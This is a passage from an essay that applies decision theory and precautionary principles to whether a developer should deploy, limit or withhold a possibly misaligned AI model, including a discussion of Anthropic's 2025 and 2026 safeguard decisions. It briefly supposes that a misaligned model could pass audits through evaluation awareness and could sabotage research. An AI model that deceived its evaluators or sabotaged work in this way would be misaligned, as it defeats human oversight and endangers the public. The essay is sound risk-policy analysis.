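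Stewart defends this order on the grounds that anything the developer chooses must be the best option on at least one reasonable view of the probabilities. This might reassure people who think that decisions should weigh gains against losses. People who care more about precaution could reverse the steps, as the philosopher Paul Bartha and coauthors have proposed, by avoiding catastrophe first and maximising expected utility second. The reversed order also leads to limited deployment if only the loss of 1000 counts as a catastrophe, but it leads to withholding if the loss of 80 counts too.

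Stewart mentions a third view, that a large enough advantage in either security or expected utility should outweigh a small disadvantage in the other. This is attractive because neither order of steps allows such a compromise, but Stewart doesn't know of a precise and coherent version.

The two-step rule addresses the objection that such rules are too permissive, but the most worried expert again determines the choice. A developer who wants to avoid this could use minimax regret for the second step, but would then have to defend minimax regret.

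### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person could never have imprecise probabilities, because there is no acceptable rule for acting on them.

Suppose your probability of rain tomorrow runs from 10% to 80%. You know that you will be offered two bets, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5.

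Bet A is worth taking if the probability of rain is below 60%, and Bet B if it is above 40%. Your range includes values on both sides of each cutoff, so E-admissibility and maximality both allow you to reject Bet A and then reject Bet B. You lose nothing by doing so, but you miss the $5 that accepting both bets would have guaranteed. A person with a single probability would always accept at least one of the bets.

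A company could make the same mistake. Suppose one department is considering a product that yields 10 if a system is aligned and −85 if it is misaligned. Another is considering a safeguard for the company's existing uses of the system, which yields −5 if it is aligned and 90 if it is misaligned. With priors for misalignment from 0.001 to 0.25, each department may turn its project down, even though the two projects together would yield 5 in either state.

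Elga considers several ways to rule out rejecting both bets:

- You could bet according to the midpoint of your range, which is 45%. But then you would value a ticket paying $100 if it rains at exactly $45, and if your evidence supports a price that precise, you have little reason to object to a precise probability.
- Rejecting Bet A could narrow your range to between 60% and 80%, so that you then accept Bet B. But your choice isn't evidence about the weather. You shouldn't become more confident of rain just because you decided to wear a poncho.
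- You could plan to accept Bet B if you reject Bet A, or regard the sequence of two rejections as irrational even though each is fine alone. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. Whether she has already rejected Bet A or never heard of it, accepting Bet B has the same consequences for her, so rationality can't require different choices in the two situations.

Defenders of imprecise probability have answered in several ways. Levi accepted the result because he thought a rational person has no duty to use the same probability in two separate decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele also think a rule may permit someone to reject both bets. They add that Elga's reasoning, if valid, would show that no two goods are ever incommensurable, which seems too strong. The encyclopedia also notes that a lack of good decision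 rules would not make imprecise probabilities a bad description of belief.

Others found that maxmin expected utility works for someone who thinks ahead. Such a person will see that accepting Bet A leads to accepting Bet B and a sure $5, while rejecting Bet A leads to rejecting Bet B and getting nothing, so they accept both. Elga conceded in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) that the argument fails against this rule, and pointed out that the rule can require people to pay to avoid information. The argument fails against the two-step rule for the same reason.

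In *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, Lennertz follows the philosopher Sarah Moss and looks for the answer in the philosophy of mind rather than in a new decision rule. On this view, a person with imprecise probabilities identifies with a precise probability when they need to act. A developer that acted on 5% in both decisions would not give up the sure gain, but it would still need to explain why it chose 5%.

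In July 2026, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum with the same title as the paper, *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, used this argument against the claim that our ignorance of remote effects leaves no impartial reason to prefer any action over another.

For deployment decisions, Elga's argument is mainly a reason to consider related choices together. Doing both yields 5 in either state and doing neither yields 0, so if the company above compares all four combinations of product and safeguard, doing neither fails all three tests. Sally's case is less persuasive here because a company can keep records and bind its departments to a plan, and a regulator can require it to submit the product and the safeguard together.

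Elga also says that more than one precise probability may be reasonable on the same evidence. Two developers could therefore accept his whole argument, assign misalignment probabilities of 0.001 and 0.25, and still disagree about whether to release the system.

### When every prior points the same way

With two options, the developer often doesn't need to choose between these rules. If every prior in the set is on the same side of the threshold probability, one option has the higher expected utility under every prior. That option therefore has the higher minimum and the higher maximum expected utility, involves no regret under any prior in the set, and is the only option that is E-admissible or maximal. Under Bewley's rule, the developer also chooses it, whichever option is the status quo.

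Interval dominance fits this pattern when comparing full deployment with withholding, because withholding yields zero at every prior. It can fail when comparing full with limited deployment, as it did when the priors ranged from 8% to 25%.

| Loss from deploying a misaligned system | Threshold probability | Where the priors from 0.001 to 0.25 fall | Choice between deploying and withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
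| 200 | 33.3% | All below | Deploy |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | On both sides | Depends on the rule |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | All above | Withhold |

The sceptics and the concerned group would agree on deploying if the loss were below 300, and on withholding if it were above about 100,000. Their disagreement about the probability matters only between those values. With a loss of a million, full deployment has an expected utility of about −900 even at the sceptics' probability of 0.001. Withholding is still better when limited deployment is an option, if the loss from limited deployment stays at 8% of the full loss, because its expected utility at that probability is about −50.

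In such cases, nobody has to settle which experts are right, which formula should combine their estimates, how pessimistic to be about the set, or whether a rational person can have imprecise probabilities. A regulator could explain the decision to each group using that group's own numbers.

Agreement among the rules still depends on which experts are in the set. Adding one who put the probability at one in 100,000, below the 0.01% threshold, would make the choice depend on the rule again. The agreement is also limited to rules based on ordinary expected utility. With a loss of 200, a developer who gives bad outcomes extra weight by squaring the probability of alignment would withhold at a prior of 25%, although every rule in this comparison favours deploying.

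The largest remaining dispute is about the payoffs. Suppose a rival's similar system would cause nearly the same catastrophe anyway, so withholding would prevent only 200 of the million in losses, while deploying an aligned system would still bring a gain of 100. Deploying would then have the higher expected payoff under every prior in the set. Each company could make this calculation about the others, so a regulator would need to estimate the payoffs for the whole industry rather than for one company at a time.

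## When caution is rational: Rawls's conditions applied to AI

Lawmakers who deal with uncertain dangers appeal to the precautionary principle more often than to maximin or E-admissibility, which they rarely mention. The precautionary principle is a family of principles that call for measures against a serious threat before anyone has established its probability. Some versions would stop almost any new technology, so philosophers who defend precaution have tried to specify when it is reasonable. One influential answer builds on the conditions John Rawls attached to maximin.

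### Weak and strong forms

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces the idea of precaution partly to past mistakes. Regulators often disregarded the danger of asbestos because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease. By the time scientists proved it, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference. When there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This is a weak form of the principle because it only removes one excuse for doing nothing. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger form at the Wingspread Conference in 1998. It says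 that people should take precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if the science of cause and effect is incomplete, and that whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof.

The weak form of the precautionary principle gives AI developers little guidance. A developer couldn't refuse to pay for cheap monitoring on the grounds that nobody has proved its system misaligned, but it could still choose full deployment, limited deployment or withholding. The strong form is too restrictive because it requires developers to prove that their systems are safe before deploying them. If misaligned systems pass audits about as often as aligned ones, no developer can provide that proof, and no capable model could be deployed.

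### Gardiner's version

Gardiner (2006), in *A core precautionary principle*, looked for a principle between these extremes. He started from Rawls, who regarded maximin as a rule of thumb for special circumstances that meet three conditions: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and could face an outcome that "one can hardly accept" under the other options. Rawls thought the case for maximin was strongest when all three conditions held to the highest degree. Gardiner added a fourth condition, that the threats must be realistic.

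Sunstein quotes the example Gardiner used to explain the idea. If you choose A, you will either receive $100 or get shot. If you choose B, you will either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you don't know the odds, B seems clearly right, because an extra $50 isn't worth the risk of being shot. If you knew that A had a 99.99999% chance of paying out, you might reasonably choose it. Gardiner also gives the everyday example of insurance, where people pay a modest premium to avoid a loss they couldn't bear.

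Some people dispute that a single rule can express what precaution means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying and adding iron acetate might save it. The chemical would do some harm to land animals. Hansson values this harm at −5 and the death of the lake at −12. Some scientists think the chemical will save the lake, others think the lake will recover without it, and others think the lake will die whatever anyone does.

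The worst result of adding the chemical is a dead lake and harmed animals, valued at −17, while the worst result of doing nothing is −12. Doing nothing is therefore the maximin choice, and Hansson considers it the precautionary one. The largest regret is 5 for adding the chemical and 7 for doing nothing, so adding it is the minimax regret choice. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke think minimax regret is the better form of precaution because it gives some weight to forgone benefits.

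*There is no core to precaution* argues, against Gardiner, that precaution consists of many separate practices. Its examples come from navigation, where different kinds of caution suit different stages, from first noticing a problem to resolving it. AI developers have similarly varied practices, including audits before release, monitoring afterwards and plans for a recall. This seems a fair description of how careful people work, but it doesn't replace a decision rule, because a developer with a finished model still has to choose one of the actions in the payoff table.

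### What makes a threat realistic

Gardiner's fourth condition keeps far-fetched dangers from determining decisions, but it is not obvious how a developer without reliable probabilities can tell a realistic threat from an imaginary one.

Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, argues that we can assess a threat without reliable probabilities. We can ask whether scientists understand a mechanism that would produce the harm, whether independent lines of evidence point to it, how far experts agree, whether the system tends to produce surprises, and whether anything similar has happened before. At a minimum, the threat must have a credible scientific basis. Fears that 5G phone networks damage health do not meet this test. If a threat passes, Hopster allows the remaining standard of evidence to fall as the possible harm grows. The minimum test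 must come first because otherwise anyone could justify drastic measures by describing a large enough disaster.

The answers to these questions are mixed for misalignment. Evaluation awareness is a plausible mechanism, because it could let a misaligned model pass its audits, and surprises are likely in a technology that changes this fast. But experts disagree widely, no AI system has caused a catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject the usual analogies. Misalignment still has much more support than the 5G fears, and even the sceptical experts didn't put the risk of an AI catastrophe at zero.

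Critics doubt that such a test can work without probabilities. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, points out that an acceptable threshold would vary with the danger. A 0.01% risk of a nuclear plant accident might be tolerable when a 0.001% risk of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory is not. Setting these thresholds requires probabilities, and a regulator who has them could use ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead. However, the test may need less information than cost-benefit analysis does. A regulator might need to know only that the probability of misalignment exceeds 0.01% to find that it is a realistic threat, but must also know whether it is above or below 7.1% to maximise expected utility in the deployment example.

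Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, objects that any cutoff is arbitrary. Munthe also objects that ignoring a danger because it is uncertain conflicts with the main reason people worry about existential risks, which is that the harm would be so great, even though its likelihood is vague. Hopster accepts that the boundary may be vague but thinks there are clear cases on either side.

Another dispute concerns weak evidence. Suppose an argument implies a 25% chance of misalignment, and the developer is 40% confident in the argument. Multiplying gives 10%. J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson object that this makes the threat appear less realistic the less the developer trusts the argument, when greater uncertainty should make people more careful. Hopster replies that multiplying is correct once the worst realistic outcome is fixed, since doubt about the evidence can be a reason to consider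 worse outcomes but can't make a particular outcome more likely. That is reasonable, but the calculation also assumes there is no risk if the argument is wrong. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, so 10% is a minimum.

Hopster and Gardiner, who give two leading accounts of precaution, disagree about what to do after a threat passes the test. If the realistic range for the probability of a catastrophe runs from 0.001% to 10%, Hopster would focus on 10%. In the example, where the priors range from 0.001 to 0.25, a developer who did the same would use 0.25 and choose limited deployment, as under maxmin expected utility. A developer who followed Gardiner and found all the conditions met would apply maximin and withhold the system.

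### Unreliable probabilities and unacceptable outcomes

Developers lack a reliable single probability of misalignment, but the experts' estimates at least set bounds on it. Developers would therefore fail Gardiner's first condition if it required them to have no information about probabilities at all. Hopster thinks this strict reading can't be right, because evidence strong enough to make a threat realistic would also support at least a rough probability. The deployment decision meets the condition fairly well on the looser reading, which requires only that probabilities be too unclear to rely on.

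Phillips-Robins rejects even the looser reading. He sides with Milton Friedman and thinks officials should improve their estimates instead of giving them up. Sunstein's reply to Friedman applies here too, but Phillips-Robins observes that the biases distorting people's probability estimates also distort their precautionary instincts. So anyone who distrusts experts' estimates should be equally suspicious of their own sense of what is realistic.

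The condition about unacceptable outcomes applies to each option that maximin rejects, so it is harder to meet than it looks from the fact that a misaligned system might kill millions of people. In the deployment example, maximin rejects both full and limited deployment. Full deployment could lose 1000, but limited deployment could lose only 80, less than the 100 that a successful full deployment would gain. If a loss of 80 is bad but bearable, Gardiner's conditions give the developer a reason to rule out full deployment but not limited deployment. The developer could then choose between limited deployment and withholding on other grounds, such as expected utility, which is higher for limited deployment at every prior in the range.

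Someone who reads the 80 as several hundred deaths might find that loss unacceptable too, and would then withhold the system. The table doesn't show what its numbers stand for, so the developer would have to say which losses it considers unacceptable before applying the principle.

### Whether the gains matter little

The condition about gains is the hardest to defend for AI. In the example, withholding guarantees a payoff of zero, so the condition holds only if the developer cares very little about doing better than zero.

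Sunstein thinks this is implausible for most real policies, because eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He makes the same point about pandemics, where it might require people to stay at home "today, tomorrow and the day after". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects great benefits in medicine, science, poverty reduction and the quality of life. His company sells AI, but many people without that interest expect some of the same benefits. If success added centuries to people's lives, as in Bostrom's calculations, the gains would be larger than almost anything else a person could care about.

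Defenders of the condition can interpret it in relative terms. Gardiner argued that stabilising the climate would be expensive in absolute terms but manageable, especially compared with the potential costs of climate change. Similarly, a gain of 100 is small beside a loss of 1000. Jonathan Aldred offers a different reading, on which some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. The condition would then hold however valuable AI became. Few people live by that standard. Parents drive their children to the beach, for example, despite a small risk of the worst outcome they can imagine.

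A better defence is that the developer is deciding about one model, and withholding it mostly delays the benefits. If the delay is six months, the condition seems close to true for most users of a slightly better coding assistant, but it is false for a patient the model would have helped save who dies during the delay. The condition also becomes less plausible with repetition, because each delay may do little harm, but a regulator who applied the same reasoning to every new model would eventually give up most of AI's benefits.

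Sunstein's triviality objection is that maximin applies only in easy cases. If avoiding an uncertain catastrophe costs a dollar, everyone would pay it without needing a principle. If it costs a great deal, the condition about gains isn't met and maximin doesn't apply. Its defenders would have to drop that condition to use maximin in the cases people argue about.

The objection is too strong, because the amount given up can fall between a dollar and a great deal. Suppose the developer improves limited deployment so that it yields 95 with an aligned system and still loses only 80 with a misaligned one. Choosing it over full deployment gives up 5 if the system is aligned and avoids an extra loss of 920 if it is misaligned. Someone who maximised expected utility would still prefer full deployment if the probability of misalignment were below about 0.5%, which the sceptics believe it is. Between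 these two options, Gardiner's principle would favour limited deployment without anyone having to settle whether the sceptics are right.

Dropping the condition would also have a drawback. Munthe describes existential risks as black holes for resources, because the harm is so large that there always seems to be a reason to spend more time and money investigating it. He thinks any account of precaution must limit the benefits we give up and the risks we create by taking precautions. He suggests, among other things, that people should accept much greater sacrifices to avoid a dangerous option when another option is good enough. So a developer that can give vetted users most of a model's benefits has a much stronger case for caution than one whose only alternative is to release nothing.

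### Comparing magnitudes without probabilities

Sunstein leaves room for regulators to choose by the worst case. He proposes a rough cost-benefit analysis without probabilities, in which a regulator asks how much worse one option's worst case is than the other's, and how much would be lost by avoiding it.

In Sunstein's example, one option could yield anything from −5 to 10 and another anything from −6 to 15. Maximin favours the first because its worst case is better. Sunstein would choose the second if 15 is much better than 10 and the difference between −5 and −6 hardly matters. If that difference is a matter of life and death, maximin becomes far more attractive.

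| Choice in the deployment example | Improvement in the best case | Deterioration in the worst case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instead of limited deployment | 70 | 920 | About 13 |
| Full deployment instead of withholding | 100 | 1000 | 10 |
| Limited deployment instead of withholding | 30 | 80 | About 2.7 |

On this comparison, the case against full deployment is strong, but the case for withholding the system rather than deploying it in a limited way is much weaker. Sunstein gives no ratio at which caution becomes reasonable. A regulator who considers 13 to 1 decisive makes the same choice as an expected utility maximiser who puts the probability of misalignment above 7.1%. The method is therefore most useful when the magnitudes are so lopsided that almost any reasonable probability would give the same answer. In closer cases, the regulator is judging the odds or how cautious to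 be, and Sunstein agrees that decision theory can't supply that judgement.

Sunstein also mentions experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer on how people want to distribute goods. Most participants wanted the highest average, provided that nobody fell below a minimum. Sunstein finds a similar approach plausible for risks. If a developer refused any option that could lose more than 100, it would rule out full deployment and could compare the other two options by their averages. The developer would have to justify its limit, because a limit of 50 would rule out limited deployment too.

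Despite these qualifications, Sunstein ultimately favors caution. When the probability of catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he considers strong protective measures reasonable, for AI as for pandemics and climate change. If people take too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it". That attitude is easier to accept for monitoring and restricted access than for a ban, since he himself argues that a ban could sacrifice extraordinary benefits.

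### Catastrophe on both sides

Withholding a system could sometimes lead to disaster too. Phillips-Robins writes that AI might design cures for the worst diseases or might destroy humanity, and that the precautionary principle can't show whether building it or refraining is riskier. Amodei argues that holding back is also dangerous because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and because well-built AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against careless or malicious ones. He considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, but argues that companies should slow down.

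Suppose a third state is possible, in which the system is aligned and only its full deployment would prevent another catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic.

| Option | Aligned, no other catastrophe | Misaligned | Aligned, another catastrophe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 100 | −1000 | 100 | 1000 |
| Limited deployment | 30 | −80 | −1000 | 1100 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | −1000 | 1100 |

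Every option now has a worst outcome of −1000, so maximin produces a three-way tie. The developer can break the tie with leximin, which compares the next-worst outcomes. These are 100 for full deployment, −80 for limited deployment and 0 for withholding, so adding one possibility has moved a cautious developer from withholding the system to releasing it to everyone. Minimax regret also selects full deployment.

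This reversal is fragile. If a misaligned system could cause a loss of 1001 instead of 1000, full deployment would have the worst possible outcome, and a developer using leximin would withhold. Minimax regret would still favour full deployment until the loss exceeded 1100. The table also omits the case where the system is misaligned and the other catastrophe strikes anyway. If the two harms added up, full deployment could lead to a loss of 2000, and maximin would again favour withholding. If both catastrophes meant extinction, the harms couldn't add up, and the tie would remain.

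The reversal depends most on the assumption that only full deployment would help. If vetted researchers with limited access could also stop the pandemic, limited deployment would yield 30 in the third state. Its worst outcome would be −80 and its largest regret 80, so both maximin and minimax regret would favour it.

Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic applies to this danger as well. The danger is real only if another catastrophe would strike, this system could prevent it, a restricted release would not be enough, and no later system would arrive in time. Each condition is possible, but a company that cites them to justify a release should have to provide evidence for all four. A regulator who demanded evidence of misalignment but accepted the other catastrophe without evidence would be applying precaution only to the second threat.

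Even rough probabilities help here. The third state reverses the decision under leximin, but giving it a 1% chance barely changes the decision under expected utility. Full deployment would then have the highest expected utility if the probability of misalignment were below about 8.1%, rather than 7.1%.

### Two decisions by Anthropic

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows what a precautionary rule looks like in practice. The company applied a stricter set of safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, before it had determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that its policy required stronger protections if a model reached certain capability thresholds, or if the company hadn't yet determined that the model was far enough below them. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*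 quotes the company calling the move "a precautionary and provisional action".

The safeguards were meant to stop people from using the model to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to prevent the theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. Separate AI classifiers checked requests and answers and blocked dangerous ones. More than 100 security controls protected the weights, including limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems.

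Anthropic's decision to use the stronger safeguards resembles the Wingspread form, since the company had to show that the weaker ones were enough. It also fits Gardiner's conditions well, because the possible harm was catastrophic, the evidence about the model's abilities was unclear, and little would be lost by taking precautions. Anthropic expected moderate extra computing costs and occasional blocking of legitimate requests. Customers still got the model, and the company could relax the safeguards if later tests showed that the model didn't need them. Sunstein might call this close to the trivial case, though Anthropic could have saved money by waiting for proof that the safeguards were needed.

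The second decision is from November 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and research automation is a plausible cause. In a securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. On November 9, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

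Allowing expectations to count is precautionary in the sense of the Rio Declaration, because the company doesn't have to wait for proof. A rule based on observation alone would respond late, since the research behind the models is already finished by the time benchmark results show faster progress. The observed evidence was also close to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from the company's private figures, just short of the required doubling. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then. Cotra read the later evidence as showing that Anthropic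 had crossed it before the company said so.

Outsiders can't easily judge a decision that is based on forecasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The redacted material includes forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason may be sound, but the redactions prevent the public from applying anything like Hopster's test to the forecasts.

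The response is also milder than the word "threshold" might suggest, so a policy can be precautionary about when a company acts without requiring it to do much. Zinner lists Anthropic's plans, which include recording critical AI development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, and assessing alignment more systematically. The policy recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following those alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the first version of the policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level.

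Both decisions concern capabilities. The first was about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and the second was about how fast AI is speeding up its own development. These facts are relevant to the −1000 in the payoff table, but not to the probability of misalignment.

A developer could extend the 2025 rule to misalignment by keeping strict safeguards on any model until it has determined that misalignment is sufficiently unlikely. For weapons knowledge, the developer might resolve the question with more testing and then relax its safeguards. If misaligned systems pass audits as often as aligned ones, more audits would never resolve the question of misalignment, and the provisional safeguards would become permanent.

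## What impossibility theorems show about precautionary rules

A regulator might find maximin too strict and expected utility too permissive, and want a rule in between. This rule would require people to avoid clearly greater risks of catastrophe, but let them ignore trivial differences in risk and accept a little danger in return for large benefits. Philosophers have tried to state such a rule precisely, and have proved that it conflicts with principles most people accept. This kind of proof, called an impossibility theorem, shows that several conditions, each attractive on its own, can't all hold, but not which one to give up.

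### A precautionary rule and a trade-off condition

The philosopher Martin Peterson published two such theorems in 2006. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) sets out and criticises the stronger one. Peterson looked for a version of the precautionary principle so weak that every defender would have to accept it. His version applies when two options could each lead to an equally bad catastrophe and neither chance is negligible. The chooser must then reject an option if it is sufficiently more likely than the other to lead to the catastrophe.

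Let c(X) be the probability that option X leads to catastrophe, and let δ be the smallest difference in this probability that counts as sufficient. If c(Y) − c(X) ≥ δ, the chooser must prefer X to Y, whatever benefits Y offers. Peterson needed only a ranking of likelihoods, but numerical probabilities make the rule easier to follow.

We can apply the rule to the deployment example by treating the loss of 80 under limited deployment as an 8% chance of the full loss of 1000. If p is the probability of misalignment, full deployment then leads to catastrophe with probability p and limited deployment with probability 0.08p. With δ at one percentage point, the developer must reject full deployment in favour of limited deployment once p reaches about 1.1%, which is much stricter than the 7.1% threshold under expected utility. The experts' priors run from 0.1% to 25%, so they fall on both sides of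 the new threshold and the disagreement still affects the decision.

Peterson's other main premise is an Archimedean condition. It requires that if someone's ordinary prospects get worse, some reduction in the risk of catastrophe would exactly make up for it. Boyer-Kassem illustrates this with a gamble that has equal chances of +10, +5, −5 and −10. Moving ten percentage points of probability from +10 to +5 makes the gamble worse, and moving ten points from −10 to −5 restores its value. The condition assumes that catastrophic risks and ordinary goods can be traded off, at least to some extent.

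### Peterson's theorem and the replies

Peterson proved that nobody's preferences can satisfy both the precautionary rule and the Archimedean condition if they also meet the standard requirements of dominance, completeness (people can compare any two options) and transitivity (someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). Peterson concluded that the precautionary principle can't be a rule for choosing actions, although it might still guide what people believe or how they go about making decisions.

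Boyer-Kassem accepts the proof but rejects some of its premises. His main objection is that the precautionary principle exists because some outcomes seem too bad for ordinary benefits to outweigh. Anyone who thinks this already rejects the Archimedean condition, so the conflict between the principle and the condition is unsurprising. In *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017), Peterson maintains his conclusion. But Boyer-Kassem's second article, *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017), quotes him as conceding that the intuition behind the Archimedean condition is "at odds with the precautionary principle". Boyer-Kassem therefore thinks the theorem shows only where precaution departs from cost-benefit analysis.

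This reply works for people who reject all trade-offs involving catastrophe. Most defenders of precaution don't want to go that far, and Daniel Steel, a leading one, notes that they often dismiss absolutist readings as unfair distortions. Steel has a different objection, which Stefánsson (2018) quotes in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*. Suppose someone can sort outcomes only into excellent, good, poor and catastrophic, and can grade the evidence for each only roughly. They can't find the increase in the risk of catastrophe that would exactly cancel a better chance of an excellent outcome. Many AI developers are in roughly this position, so it would be unreasonable to require them to find exact trade-offs.

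Boyer-Kassem also objects that Peterson's framework requires a complete list of outcomes, whereas precaution matters most when people can't list them all. For example, when manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons, the list of possible harms did not include ozone damage. Peterson replies that the theorem doesn't depend on what the chooser knows, only on whether someone with more information could rank the outcomes and their likelihoods. Boyer-Kassem accepts this for likelihoods, but thinks some outcomes might be impossible to compare however much anyone learned.

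His last objection is that Peterson's rule considers only the most likely route to catastrophe under each option. Suppose a repair team can fix a leaking nuclear plant in two ways. Method Y kills the team in one situation, which has a 10% chance of occurring. Method X kills the team in five other situations, each with about a 4% chance. (The percentages are illustrative.) The rule favours method X because 4% is lower than 10%, although method X's total chance of killing the team is about 20%.

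Peterson answers that it is better to merge the five situations into one. Boyer-Kassem replies that Peterson gives no reason for this, and that it is unclear what to merge when the situations differ. This matters for AI because a misaligned system could cause a catastrophe in several ways, such as sabotaging research or helping someone build a weapon. A developer who compared only the most likely route to catastrophe under each option could choose the more dangerous option.

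Stefánsson avoids this objection by considering only options with a single possible catastrophe each. A general precautionary rule should cover these simple cases too, so if it fails in them, it needs changing.

### Ignoring small differences in risk

Stefánsson answers Steel by weakening the Archimedean condition. The weaker version requires only that better ordinary prospects can at least make up for some noticeable increase in the risk of catastrophe, not that they cancel it exactly. Stefánsson compares this to judging lives by their pleasure and freedom. A life with 10 units of pleasure and 2 of freedom may be at least as good as one with 2 of pleasure and 3 of freedom, even if no two different mixtures are exactly equally good.

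Stefánsson gives AI research as one example of an acceptable trade-off. He writes that most people support it because it promises fewer traffic deaths, less pollution and more accurate diagnoses, even though it plausibly makes a catastrophe more likely. This shows that people accept such trade-offs in practice, but not that they are right to, and many may never have considered the risk.

Even the weaker condition causes problems. Suppose companies want to release 20 models one after another. Each release adds half a percentage point to the probability of catastrophe, but its benefits more than make up for the added risk. The regulator ignores differences in risk of less than one percentage point.

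| Models released | Total added risk | Difference from releasing one fewer | Difference from releasing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 points | 0.5 points, ignored | 0.5 points, ignored |
| 2 | 1 point | 0.5 points, ignored | 1 point, counts |
| 10 | 5 points | 0.5 points, ignored | 5 points, counts |
| 20 | 10 points | 0.5 points, ignored | 10 points, counts |

Each time, the regulator compares one more release with stopping and approves the release. It approves all 20 models, which together add ten points of risk. But if the regulator compared releasing all 20 with releasing none, the same rule would require it to prefer releasing none.

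The problem starts with the second model. The regulator prefers one release to none, two releases to one, and none to two, so its preferences form a cycle. If it could choose any number of releases from zero to 20, it would always prefer some other number. If releases were reversible, someone could also exploit the regulator by charging it a small fee to allow the first model, another to allow the second and a third to withdraw both. It would pay all three and end up where it started.

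Stefánsson's proof generalises this example. Under the weak Archimedean condition, enough ordinary benefits can compensate for some small increase in risk, whatever option we start from. If we repeat this step, transitivity implies that the last option is at least as good as the first. But once the total increase in risk reaches δ, the precautionary rule requires the chooser to prefer the first option. The proof doesn't need dominance, but it assumes that the risk of catastrophe can rise far enough to trigger the rule, which a defender of precaution could hardly deny.

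A regulator therefore shouldn't judge each new model only against the models already on the market, because every release raises the baseline for the next one. It could instead compare every proposal with a world in which companies had released none of the models. In the example, it would then stop after the first release. But this is in effect a limit on total risk, which causes a different problem.

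### Setting a limit on risk

Under a threshold rule, the regulator ignores risks up to some limit t. When the catastrophes are equally bad, it must prefer B to A if c(A) is above t and c(B) is not. Unlike the rule about differences, this rule is compatible with transitivity, even when combined with a slightly weaker version of the trade-off condition.

Suppose the limit is 1% and applies only to the risk that the new models add. Each of the 20 releases adds 0.5%, so the regulator can approve any one of them on its own. Together they add 10%, so it must prefer no releases to all 20. This violates a principle that Stefánsson calls sub-alternative dominance. If an option is at least as good as another in every part, and the parts don't affect one another, it should be at least as good overall. For example, someone who would rather live in Boston than Miami in every season should prefer living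 in Boston all year.

The proviso that the parts don't affect one another is important. On any particular evening, a person might reasonably prefer having a few drinks to not drinking, but still prefer never drinking to drinking every evening, because the harm from each evening depends on the others. Stefánsson shows that the threshold rule can lead to conflict even without such interactions.

In practice, this means the regulator can't safely decide on each model when its developer applies. Stefánsson gives the example of an official who approves farm chemicals. To be sure of respecting the limit, the official would have to consider together all the chemicals anyone will ever submit for approval, which is impossible. An AI regulator could set a total risk budget of one point, but the first two releases would use it up, leaving none for a later applicant with a much more useful model.

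The conflict arises when a regulator divides the decision by product, company or year, because all of those parts happen and their risks accumulate. It doesn't arise when the regulator divides the decision by whether the system is aligned. The overall probability of catastrophe is an average of the probability if the system is aligned and the probability if it is misaligned, so it can't be above the limit when both are below it.

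An expected utility maximiser can judge releases separately if they don't interact. With a loss of 1000, half a percentage point of risk lowers expected utility by 5, so the regulator could approve every model whose other benefits were worth more than 5. But if all 20 models passed this test, the regulator would accept ten percentage points of risk. Decisions made this way are consistent with one another, but they don't keep the total risk low.

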